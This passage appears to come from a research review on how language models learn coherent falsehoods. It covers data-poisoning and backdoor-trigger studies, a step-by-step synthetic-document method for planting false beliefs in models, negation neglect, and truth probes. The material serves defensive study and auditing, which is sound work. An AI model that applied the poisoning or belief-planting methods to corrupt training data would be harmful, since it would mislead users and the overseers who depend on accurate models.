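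At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 37.4 percentage points above chance, while the share was only 9 points above. Even a share calculated against only the one wrong solution in the corpus was 77.6%, because the models had also spread probability over other errors.

The original version of the work relied heavily on an experiment that this problem undermines. Krestnikov varied the number of false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Using two rules instead of one raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong evidence that the models filtered out errors they couldn't predict. But the share measured on the same models went from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pairwise accuracy was 90% and the share was 39%.

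A second experiment varied the complexity of a single false rule. The rule added an offset to a product, and the number of offsets in the rule ranged from 1 to 64. If models penalised long rules, the correct answer's share should have risen with the number of offsets. At 86 million parameters, the share instead fell from 55.6% with one offset to 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the advantage over random errors appears at every model size. The compression argument remains a motivation for the experiments and a possible interpretation of their results, but the experiments do not establish compression as the mechanism.

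An exception in the experiment on complexity shows that coherence alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the true one. With one stored offset, the false rule was perfectly coherent, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result.

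### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed how the corpus chose among them. In the learnable version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten offsets, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which. A model could learn this pattern. In the random version, nothing in the problem indicated which error would appear. Krestnikov tested larger models on problems they had not seen in training:

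| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the correct answer's share was about 49% at 474 million parameters. With a pattern that the models never learned, it was 54.8%, almost the same as with random errors. So the correct answer's share fell when the models could predict the errors.

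At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the probability shared between it and the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the results don't show that these models came to prefer the false answers. The correct answer's overall share fell below half because other possible errors also received some probability. Greater uncertainty about the arithmetic could have the same effect, and the saved results can't separate that from a shift towards the false system. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems.

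Frequency had a much larger effect than any of this. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule and 40% were correct, models of 3.5 million parameters gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed the false rule, they did so in 90% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem had only one possible false solution. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters was 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

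A falsehood may do worse when it has to agree with other material. When Krestnikov added cross-checks from other domains to the problems governed by a false rule, pairwise accuracy at 86 million parameters rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. Krestnikov did not measure the share for this condition, so part of the rise could again come from spreading probability over more errors.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics with short, clear-cut errors. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. But the experiments give a specific reason to doubt that training will remove a falsehood just because it is false, especially if it is systematic and common.

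### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could do better than this if it learned which sources to trust, just as a student who finds repeated errors in an almanac will doubt its next claim without checking it.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested for a similar effect in a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and finetuned the model in two stages:

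1. The model learned from definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings, and from separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"). Definitions with the second never did.
2. The model learned new definitions of new aliases, marked with the same two strings, but without any questions and answers that could confirm or refute them.

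When asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable string, although both sets of new definitions were correct. It had learned to absorb more from text with that string. The difference was small and noticeable only from about 1 billion parameters, and it grew with model size. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Berglund and colleagues also found in 2023 that models absorb more from reliable sources.

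When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this.

In this experiment, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. If most of a corpus repeats the same falsehood, sources that repeat it will look reliable and the few that correct it will look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model this way. Learned trust could also outweigh the evidence. When the strings correctly indicated reliability 95% of the time, a definition that contradicted the answers but carried the trusted string influenced the model more than a consistent definition with the distrusted string.

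Ordinary training text has no such strings. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge information in their prompts, points out that pretraining mixes documents from many sources without labels, so a model has to tell the sources apart mainly by style. It suggests adding labels such as web domains to the training documents, an approach researchers have so far tried only in small models.

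Later tests suggest that finished models use information about sources poorly. These tests name the source in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens in training. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at adjusting to a source's reliability. The models' own ratings of news outlets correlated moderately with outside ratings (0.41), but how far the models moved towards an outlet's claims barely correlated with its outside rating (0.089).

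In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the option it chose. Both models still moved towards the predictor's choice at both accuracy levels.

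Repetition can also override a model's preference for more credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open-weight models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media when the sources conflicted. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference, even though a copied report adds no evidence.

### The persona account of truthfulness

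A model might also connect sources that are truthful about different subjects. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that a model learns to represent these writers as a group, called a truthful persona. If a question resembles what such writers discuss, the model answers as one of them would, even on a subject where falsehoods are common.

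To test this, Joshi and colleagues finetuned the language model Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of common misconceptions, and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before the training and 58% afterwards. Training on ordinary question-and-answer datasets did not raise the share of truthful answers, and training on false answers reduced it to 7%.

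The training facts could not have supplied the test answers, so the training must have changed something more general in the model. The model may have learned a concept of truth, but it could instead have learned to reject the premise of a question, since the correct answer to many TruthfulQA questions is "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, the training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

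Their second test used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and simulated writers differed in how often they used the true one. In one version, the training data included a group of writers who were truthful about every operator. If a new writer had been truthful about three operators, a small model trained on this data gave true answers for that writer on a fourth. In another version, each training writer was truthful about only some of the operators. The model still saw true answers for every operator during training, but it gave false answers for the new writer on the fourth because the most similar writer in the training data had been wrong about it.

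On this account, a model can use one truthful group to judge claims on many subjects, but only if truthful writers share features that untruthful writers lack. Those features may be superficial. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models that learned from conflicting data tended to follow the more formal text. The Port Tamsel encyclopedia entry and harbour board minutes are both formal, so such models would tend to follow them.

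### False data in larger corpora

False documents are usually a tiny fraction of a real corpus, but they can still do harm. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a widely used dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the standard medical benchmarks. In one experiment from the study, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

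The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main indication of safety. It adds that for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious instructions in the retrieved material are often a more urgent risk than corrupted training data.

Alber and colleagues also checked model outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, so this implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

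The number of false documents may matter more than their percentage. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones. They added documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with about 250 at every size, although these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

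This result concerns a triggered behaviour, not a false belief, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. False beliefs seem to need more documents. When Slocum and colleagues planted false claims by finetuning, the claims typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible ones needed more.

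These findings seem to conflict with Krestnikov's, where percentages mattered a great deal. A plausible explanation is that Krestnikov's percentages compared rival answers to the same problem, while ordinary text contains no rival to a gibberish response to an unusual phrase. If so, the useful figure is a falsehood's share of the documents on its question, not its share of the whole corpus. A few hundred documents about Port Tamsel would be a negligible part of a web corpus but would be all it contained about the strike.

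### Falsehoods that direct questions miss

Asking a model about a false claim can mislead us about what remains after training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each falsehood. On direct tests, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

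The researchers then tested the models in a game where a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four. Models trained on false statements led the program to pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. The false training also caused other errors. With Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and most of the lost picks went to cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can pick a third city.

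Correct answers on the direct test did not rule this out. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which a correct pick changed to the false capital.

A second experiment used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, and then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, mostly with prompts that did not mention arson. The model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after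 the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

Some answers also described arson arrests without giving the false count of 183, so an audit that searched only for "183" would have missed them. The misleading wording produced such claims even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24.

### Auditing a corpus

Common ways of cleaning a corpus work best on errors that do little harm. A filter that removes near-duplicates to keep the text diverse will keep a false story if people have retold it in different words, and Krestnikov expects coordinated errors to pass through such filters. Scoring documents by how well they agree could make the problem worse. *CrEst* (2025) estimates the credibility of the documents in a model's prompt from their similarity to one another. This can expose an isolated error, but the same approach would rate the Port Tamsel documents as highly credible.

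An audit should look instead for errors that are repeated and support one another:

1. List the questions on which a wrong answer would do the most damage, and collect every document that bears on each. Search by names, places and dates, because the wording will vary.
2. Group the documents by the answer they give and count each group. Record the implied story as well as the exact figure.
3. Trace each group back to its origins, counting copies and retellings of one source once.
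4. Check whether the documents in a group also agree on details that follow from the disputed answer. If a person can predict one document's errors from another's, a model probably can too.
5. Compare the large, consistent groups with a source outside the corpus, starting with those that have few origins. Correct or remove the false ones.
6. After training, test the model with direct questions and also with summaries and decisions that depend on the answer.

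Suppose 200 documents in a corpus give the year in which a bridge opened:

| Year given | Documents | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (correct) | 90 | 14 |
| 1913 | 80 | 1 |
| Various other years | 30 | 30 |

The documents that say 1913 all come from a misprint in one guidebook. Later writers added that troops crossed the bridge during the First World War, which fits the wrong date. A model that matched how often each date appears in the documents would give the correct answer, 1931, with probability 0.45 and 1913 with probability 0.40. Removing the 30 scattered errors would raise the probability of the correct answer to only 0.53 (90 of 170), while removing the 80 documents based on the guidebook would raise it to 0.75 (90 of 120). A duplicate filter would probably have kept most of those 80 documents.

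The audit can wrongly flag true claims, since they are also repeated and mutually supporting, and some have a single origin, such as a measurement that only one laboratory has made. Only the outside check in step 5 can distinguish these claims from the guidebook's error, so the audit is no more reliable than the sources used in that check. It will also miss falsehoods on questions that nobody listed.

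The steps are inferred from experiments on small models and from probability calculations about independent witnesses. A team could first try them on a corpus into which it has inserted known errors, some scattered and some coordinated, and count how many of each kind the audit finds. People who use a commercial model usually can't inspect its training corpus, so they can run only the tests in step 6.

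## Planting a false fact to test what the model believes

The most direct way to test whether anything in a model resists a coherent falsehood is to teach it one. Researchers choose a false claim, called a planted fact, train a model on documents that all treat it as true, and then try to talk the model out of it. Because they know the right answer and can question the model before and after training, they can tell what the documents changed, which is hard to do with falsehoods the model picked up from the web.

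Slocum and colleagues planted the claim about baking cakes at 450°F and 23 other falsehoods, working mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They compared two simpler methods with training on documents. Prompting puts the claim in the instructions at the start of a conversation, and for each fact they used the most persuasive of 20 candidate prompts. Direct weight editing finds the layer where the network links a subject to a fact, such as cake baking to 350°F, and changes the weights there to link the subject to a new value.

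### Synthetic document finetuning, step by step

Synthetic document finetuning takes five steps:

1. Write a universe context, a description of a world in which the claim is true. It runs to several paragraphs and includes reasons and consequences. In the cake's universe, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. Ask a language model for types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then for ideas for individual documents of each type.
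3. Have the model write the documents, then criticise and revise them. For Slocum and colleagues, a set of 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, cost roughly $80.
4. Put the same short marker at the top of every generated document, leave the marker out of the loss calculation, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the claim tends to turn up in unrelated answers. A model with a planted story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might work the drug into advice on writing a novel.
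5. Finetune a chat model on the mixture, using the ordinary objective of predicting the next token.

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to see what made them effective. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim plainly, while realism hardly mattered. Using famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference, so in this setting the models did not seem to give credible sources more weight.

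Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context stated the false claim about as readily as models trained on many kinds of document, but applied it much less in other tasks.

### Following the cake into a Fermi estimate

Belief depth is the degree to which a planted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues measure it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it?
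- Robustness: does it keep to the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to check its own reasoning?
- Internal representation: do its activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements?

The hardest tests of generality were Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from plausible guesses. One example is estimating the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how quickly heat wears out the oven parts. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens, and a $600 set of heating elements lasts four years at 350°F but only three at 450°F. The false temperature of 450°F then raises the yearly budget from $1,500 to $2,000, even though cakes don't appear in the question.

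Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the world. For Fermi estimates, it was told to count an answer as false only if the answer stated a specific false detail, such as that professional bakers use 450°F. An answer that discussed energy use without giving a temperature counted as ambiguous and was left out of the results. The $2,000 budget alone would therefore not have counted. The scores cover only answers with a detail that showed which version they fitted, and they don't measure how far the falsehood moved the final figure.

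By this measure, prompting and document finetuning both led models to use the planted claims in indirect tasks, while direct weight editing mostly failed. Editing often changed one part of a story without connecting it to the rest. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence, then asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents attributed the growth of these programmes to the invented discovery and the invented scientists behind it. The edited model estimated the revenue without mentioning either.

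### Arguing with the model

Prompting and document finetuning gave very different results when the models were challenged. In 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In one planted story, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model gave the correct result, while the document-trained model repeated the false one, including the margin.

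They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the planted claims over four turns. In the Kansas debate, Claude objected that such a narrow win could hardly have brought an immediate six-week abortion ban into force. The document-trained model replied with more details from the planted story, such as high turnout in rural counties, and did not change its answer. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was problematic. Claude challenged the logic of the trained model's story but never cited the actual result, and a model can readily answer that kind of objection with details from a coherent story.

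Longer reasoning did not help much either, with almost no effect on the share of false answers. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and used four methods to lengthen that reasoning. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model switched between the true and the false claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on the least plausible claims and towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones.

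A model that reasons without outside information has to draw its premises from what it has learned, including the planted story. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current reasoning training does not reward a model for questioning its basic assumptions. A model trained to question them might perform better.

Outside evidence was better than argument at correcting the models. When a simulated web search returned the true version of events, the document-trained models gave up many of the false claims. But when the search returned the false version, the original model, which had no planted facts, adopted many of them. The models followed whatever authoritative text they were given, so an answer that changes after a search is only as reliable as the page the search found.

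### Where prior knowledge resists

Slocum and colleagues sorted their falsehoods by how much of the model's existing knowledge each one contradicted. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs. |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. |
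| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

The planted beliefs were mostly robust in the first three classes and often brittle in the egregious class. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. For egregious claims, models shown the true and false universe contexts side by side did not reliably choose the false one as more likely.

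Truth probes gave similar results. A standard probe classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the planted claims were the most egregious. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it.

Slocum and colleagues gave the original model two-choice questions before training and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false option. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of belief. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

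Prior knowledge is therefore a stronger check on false claims about subjects the model knows well. A true account of a Kansas referendum has to compete with 40,000 documents to correct a false one. An inverse cube law conflicts with most of the physics the model has learned, but the Port Tamsel strike conflicts with almost nothing, so even a very capable model would have little reason to doubt it.

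The check can fail even for egregious claims. One such claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" in their code and that reviewers then skip what follows. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model's answers to open-ended questions fitted this claim 80% of the time. With 2,000 documents repeated over the same number of training steps, the figure was 50%. The classes are rough, since the egregious class includes both the cake claim and the far more extreme claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places.

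High scores for events after the cutoff don't show that the documents had much effect. The original model already favoured many of the false versions, because the true events were surprising and the false version was often that they had not happened.

### Documents that say the claim is false

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were false. If a model assessed documents as it learned from them, the notice should have stopped it from believing the plausible claims too.

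In 2026 other researchers tested much heavier warnings and named the effect negation neglect. They invented six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated. They then trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model than Llama 3.3 70B, on one claim at a time:

| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
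|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The model interpreted the warnings correctly when they were in its prompt, but it still learned the claims when trained on documents containing the warnings. Adding the true version of events to the documents, such as the name of the sprinter who actually won, reduced belief to 39.9%. Negating the claim within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best, with belief at 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

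A further experiment gives a partial explanation. The researchers trained a smaller model on documents with warnings while also training it to deny the claim in conversation. It learned to do both, and predicted the documents as well as a model that believed the claim, so predicting them well did not require believing it. When the researchers stopped training the model to deny the claim but continued with the documents, the false belief quickly returned.

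Negation neglect can't be universal, because models trained on a lot of text about Harry Potter still treat him as a fictional character. This is probably because many web pages discuss the books and films as fiction, so a model has more to learn from than a label saying the story is made up. But given these results, an editor who finds a false document in a corpus should remove it or rewrite its sentences, because adding a warning may achieve very little.

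### A model trained to accept any fact

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. Then they tested it on new false facts.

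On simple questions, belief in the unseen facts rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Because a model might just be following its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger also counted only the answers that did not name the prompt as their source. By this measure, belief was about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. On false claims from two public datasets, the corresponding figures were about 0.16 and 0.6. The distinction mattered most for a larger model with 27 billion parameters, which acted on the supplied fact about 90% of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

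Training a model on one set of falsehoods can therefore weaken its resistance to others. However, the model trained this way gave up those other claims more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about the specific claim.

To look for disbelief that the answers might hide, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation in the middle of the network makes more likely. They counted how many of the ten top-ranked words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the supplied fact, the average counts were:

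| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to accept facts in the prompt | 0.013 | 0.010 |

A model finetuned on documents about a single falsehood had a count of 0.006 for that falsehood and 0.324 for falsehoods it had not trained on. This suggests that the planted claims no longer registered as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the instructions, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so a low count could mean either that the model accepts a claim or that training has suppressed the signal. The count also did not predict which claims the prompt-trained model would maintain when challenged.

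Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen outputs, to stop the model from naming the prompt as its source. The share of conversations in which it kept to the false claim after two challenges rose from 47% to 55%. They warn that these gains are hard to interpret, because the reward used almost the same criterion as their main measure of belief. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, it reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning. Anyone who trains a model on a measure of belief needs a different measure to evaluate the result.

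### Effects on other beliefs

A planted fact ought to change some of a model's other beliefs. If cakes really baked at 450°F, bakeries would use more energy. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines how far such changes spread, using truth probes on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each of three falsehoods, the study measured 20 statements that the planted claim should make more likely, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated ones. The average probe scores for the cake, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), were:

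| Statements | 3B, before → after | 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The planted claim | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Statements it should make more likely | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Negations of those statements | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.35 |

In the smaller model, related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but some unrelated beliefs changed too. In the larger model, the change was mostly limited to the planted claim. How far the change spread also depended on the subject. The claim that mathematical results vary from place to place changed related beliefs in both models. A model can therefore repeat a falsehood without adjusting related beliefs, and questions about the falsehood's consequences may expose the inconsistency.

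Probe scores are an imperfect guide to belief. Before any training, the 8B model already scored 0.85 on the discovery of a nonexistent dwarf planet. Training on falsehoods also reduced the gap between its average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on genuine mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not be the only cause.

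Statements with probe scores near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle, which seems to conflict with the idea that strong prior knowledge resists change. But a score near 0 has more room to rise, and these were mostly statements related to the planted claim. The models were also much smaller than the one Slocum and colleagues used, and a large shift in a probe score doesn't mean that the new belief would hold up if the model were challenged.

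Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning a model on documents about a single falsehood also made it more likely to judge unrelated, invented things to be real. They asked Qwen3-8B, before and after finetuning, whether various things were real or fictional. For invented names that the model had learned nothing about, such as the Ondari River, the average probability it gave to "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343. For well-known fiction such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, and confidence in real things hardly changed.

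### Acting on a claim without believing it

These tests mostly measure what a model does, and a model can act on a claim without believing it. An actor playing a baker will set the oven to 450°F if the script says so, and can make up reasons for that temperature. A model that had only learned to play along with its training documents would pass many of the same tests.

Slocum and colleagues compared a document-trained model with an ordinary model told to pretend that a planted claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions, but when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it dropped the claim much more readily than the document-trained model. It also dropped the claim much more readily in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations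 whose instructions called the claim false and asked the model to pretend it was true. The model stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions. Learning to pretend therefore seems to have different effects from learning from the documents.

This reply is weaker for more capable models, which might act as if they believed a planted fact in all of these tests without believing it. A stricter test would be to plant 100 falsehoods in a model, train it to recognise 50 of them as false, and check whether it then recognises the other 50. Success would suggest that the model had kept some record of which claims were false, but it could also have another explanation. The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and a model could learn to identify planted facts by that feature alone.

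A bakery's budget based on the model's answers will be wrong whether the model believes the 450°F figure or only acts as if it does. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Asking the model to criticise its own claim may recover the truth if it still has the correct answer, as with the law of gravity, but only an outside source can help if nothing the model has learned contradicts the falsehood.

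### Running the test

An organisation that can finetune its model can use planted facts to find out where the model's knowledge offers protection:

1. Choose false claims from the field in which the model will work, some that contradict basic knowledge and some about obscure details. Add a few true claims as controls.
2. Before training, ask a two-choice question about each claim and record the probability of the false option.
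3. Plant the claims in separate copies of the model. Check that the documents don't keep calling the claim surprising, since that can make it easy to detect.
4. Test each copy with direct questions, indirect tasks and challenges. Give the same tests to the original model and to one that has instructions to pretend.
5. Count ambiguous answers separately instead of discarding them, and keep the test questions out of training.

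Suppose an engineering firm plants two falsehoods, that water boils at 80°C at sea level and that a certain pump needs a new filter every 90 days instead of every 60. It might see these results:

| Share of answers that follow the falsehood | Boiling point | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct question | 1% | 45% |
| After planting, direct question | 55% | 96% |
| After planting, indirect task | 20% | 91% |
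| After planting, under challenge | 6% | 89% |

The firm could expect some resistance to errors about basic physics but almost none to errors about its own equipment, so it should check maintenance intervals against the manual.

The test measures how easily a model would absorb a falsehood, but it doesn't show which falsehoods the model has already absorbed. It also trains the model on a concentrated set of false documents after the main training, whereas most false documents on the web are scattered among others that may contradict them. A model that absorbs a claim under these conditions might not have absorbed it in ordinary training.

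## Looking for a truth signal inside the model

Most of the tests with planted facts judged a model by its answers. Its activations may contain information that the answers leave out, including a difference between true and false statements. Anyone who could reliably detect that difference could check a claim without an outside source. Whether this works depends on whether the difference tracks the facts or something that usually accompanies them in text, such as frequent repetition.

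### Probes trained with labels

If w·a is a truth probe's weighted total for an activation a, and b is a constant, the probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b))).

The probe's output p lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the statement is true. The activation usually comes from one layer at the statement's last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. Researchers fit the probe by adjusting its weights w and bias b to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled statements. The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Researchers can leave whole topics out of the training set to test whether the probe works on new subjects.

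Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. The total is 2.0, so p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the label is "true" and 2.13 if it is "false", so a "false" label would change the weights much more.

A common measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

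Probes trained on labelled data can work very well on simple facts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements about which languages people speak. In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, the probes distinguished true statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy.

However, a probe learns whatever best separates the two labelled groups, which may not be truth. People also can't supply labels for questions they can't answer, which is where a truth signal would be most useful.

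### Probes trained without labels

In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
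4. Fit the probe to make the loss as small as possible over all the pairs.

Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. The loss for each pair has two terms:

- Consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1.
- Confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero when one of the outputs is 0.

For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The confidence term prevents a probe from reaching zero loss by giving 0.5 to everything, because it raises that probe's loss to 0.25 on every pair.

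Swapping the probe's two outputs leaves the loss unchanged. If the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the terms are still 0.01 and 0.04. This holds for each question separately, so a probe that favours the wrong answer to half the questions can have the same loss as one that is always right. The main restriction is that the probe must be able to compute its pattern of answers from the activations.

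Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of argument against CCS in 2023. Any feature that flips between a statement and its negation can satisfy the loss. Suppose each prompt about Port Tamsel mentions what the harbour master believes, and the harbour master wrongly believes there was a strike. A probe that detects agreement with the harbour master might give 0.99 to "Yes, there was a strike" and 0.01 to "No", while a probe that detects truth might give 0.01 and 0.99. Both probes would have a loss of 0.0001.

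Salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the activations, partly determines which feature the search finds. Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS could pick up the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the correct answer.

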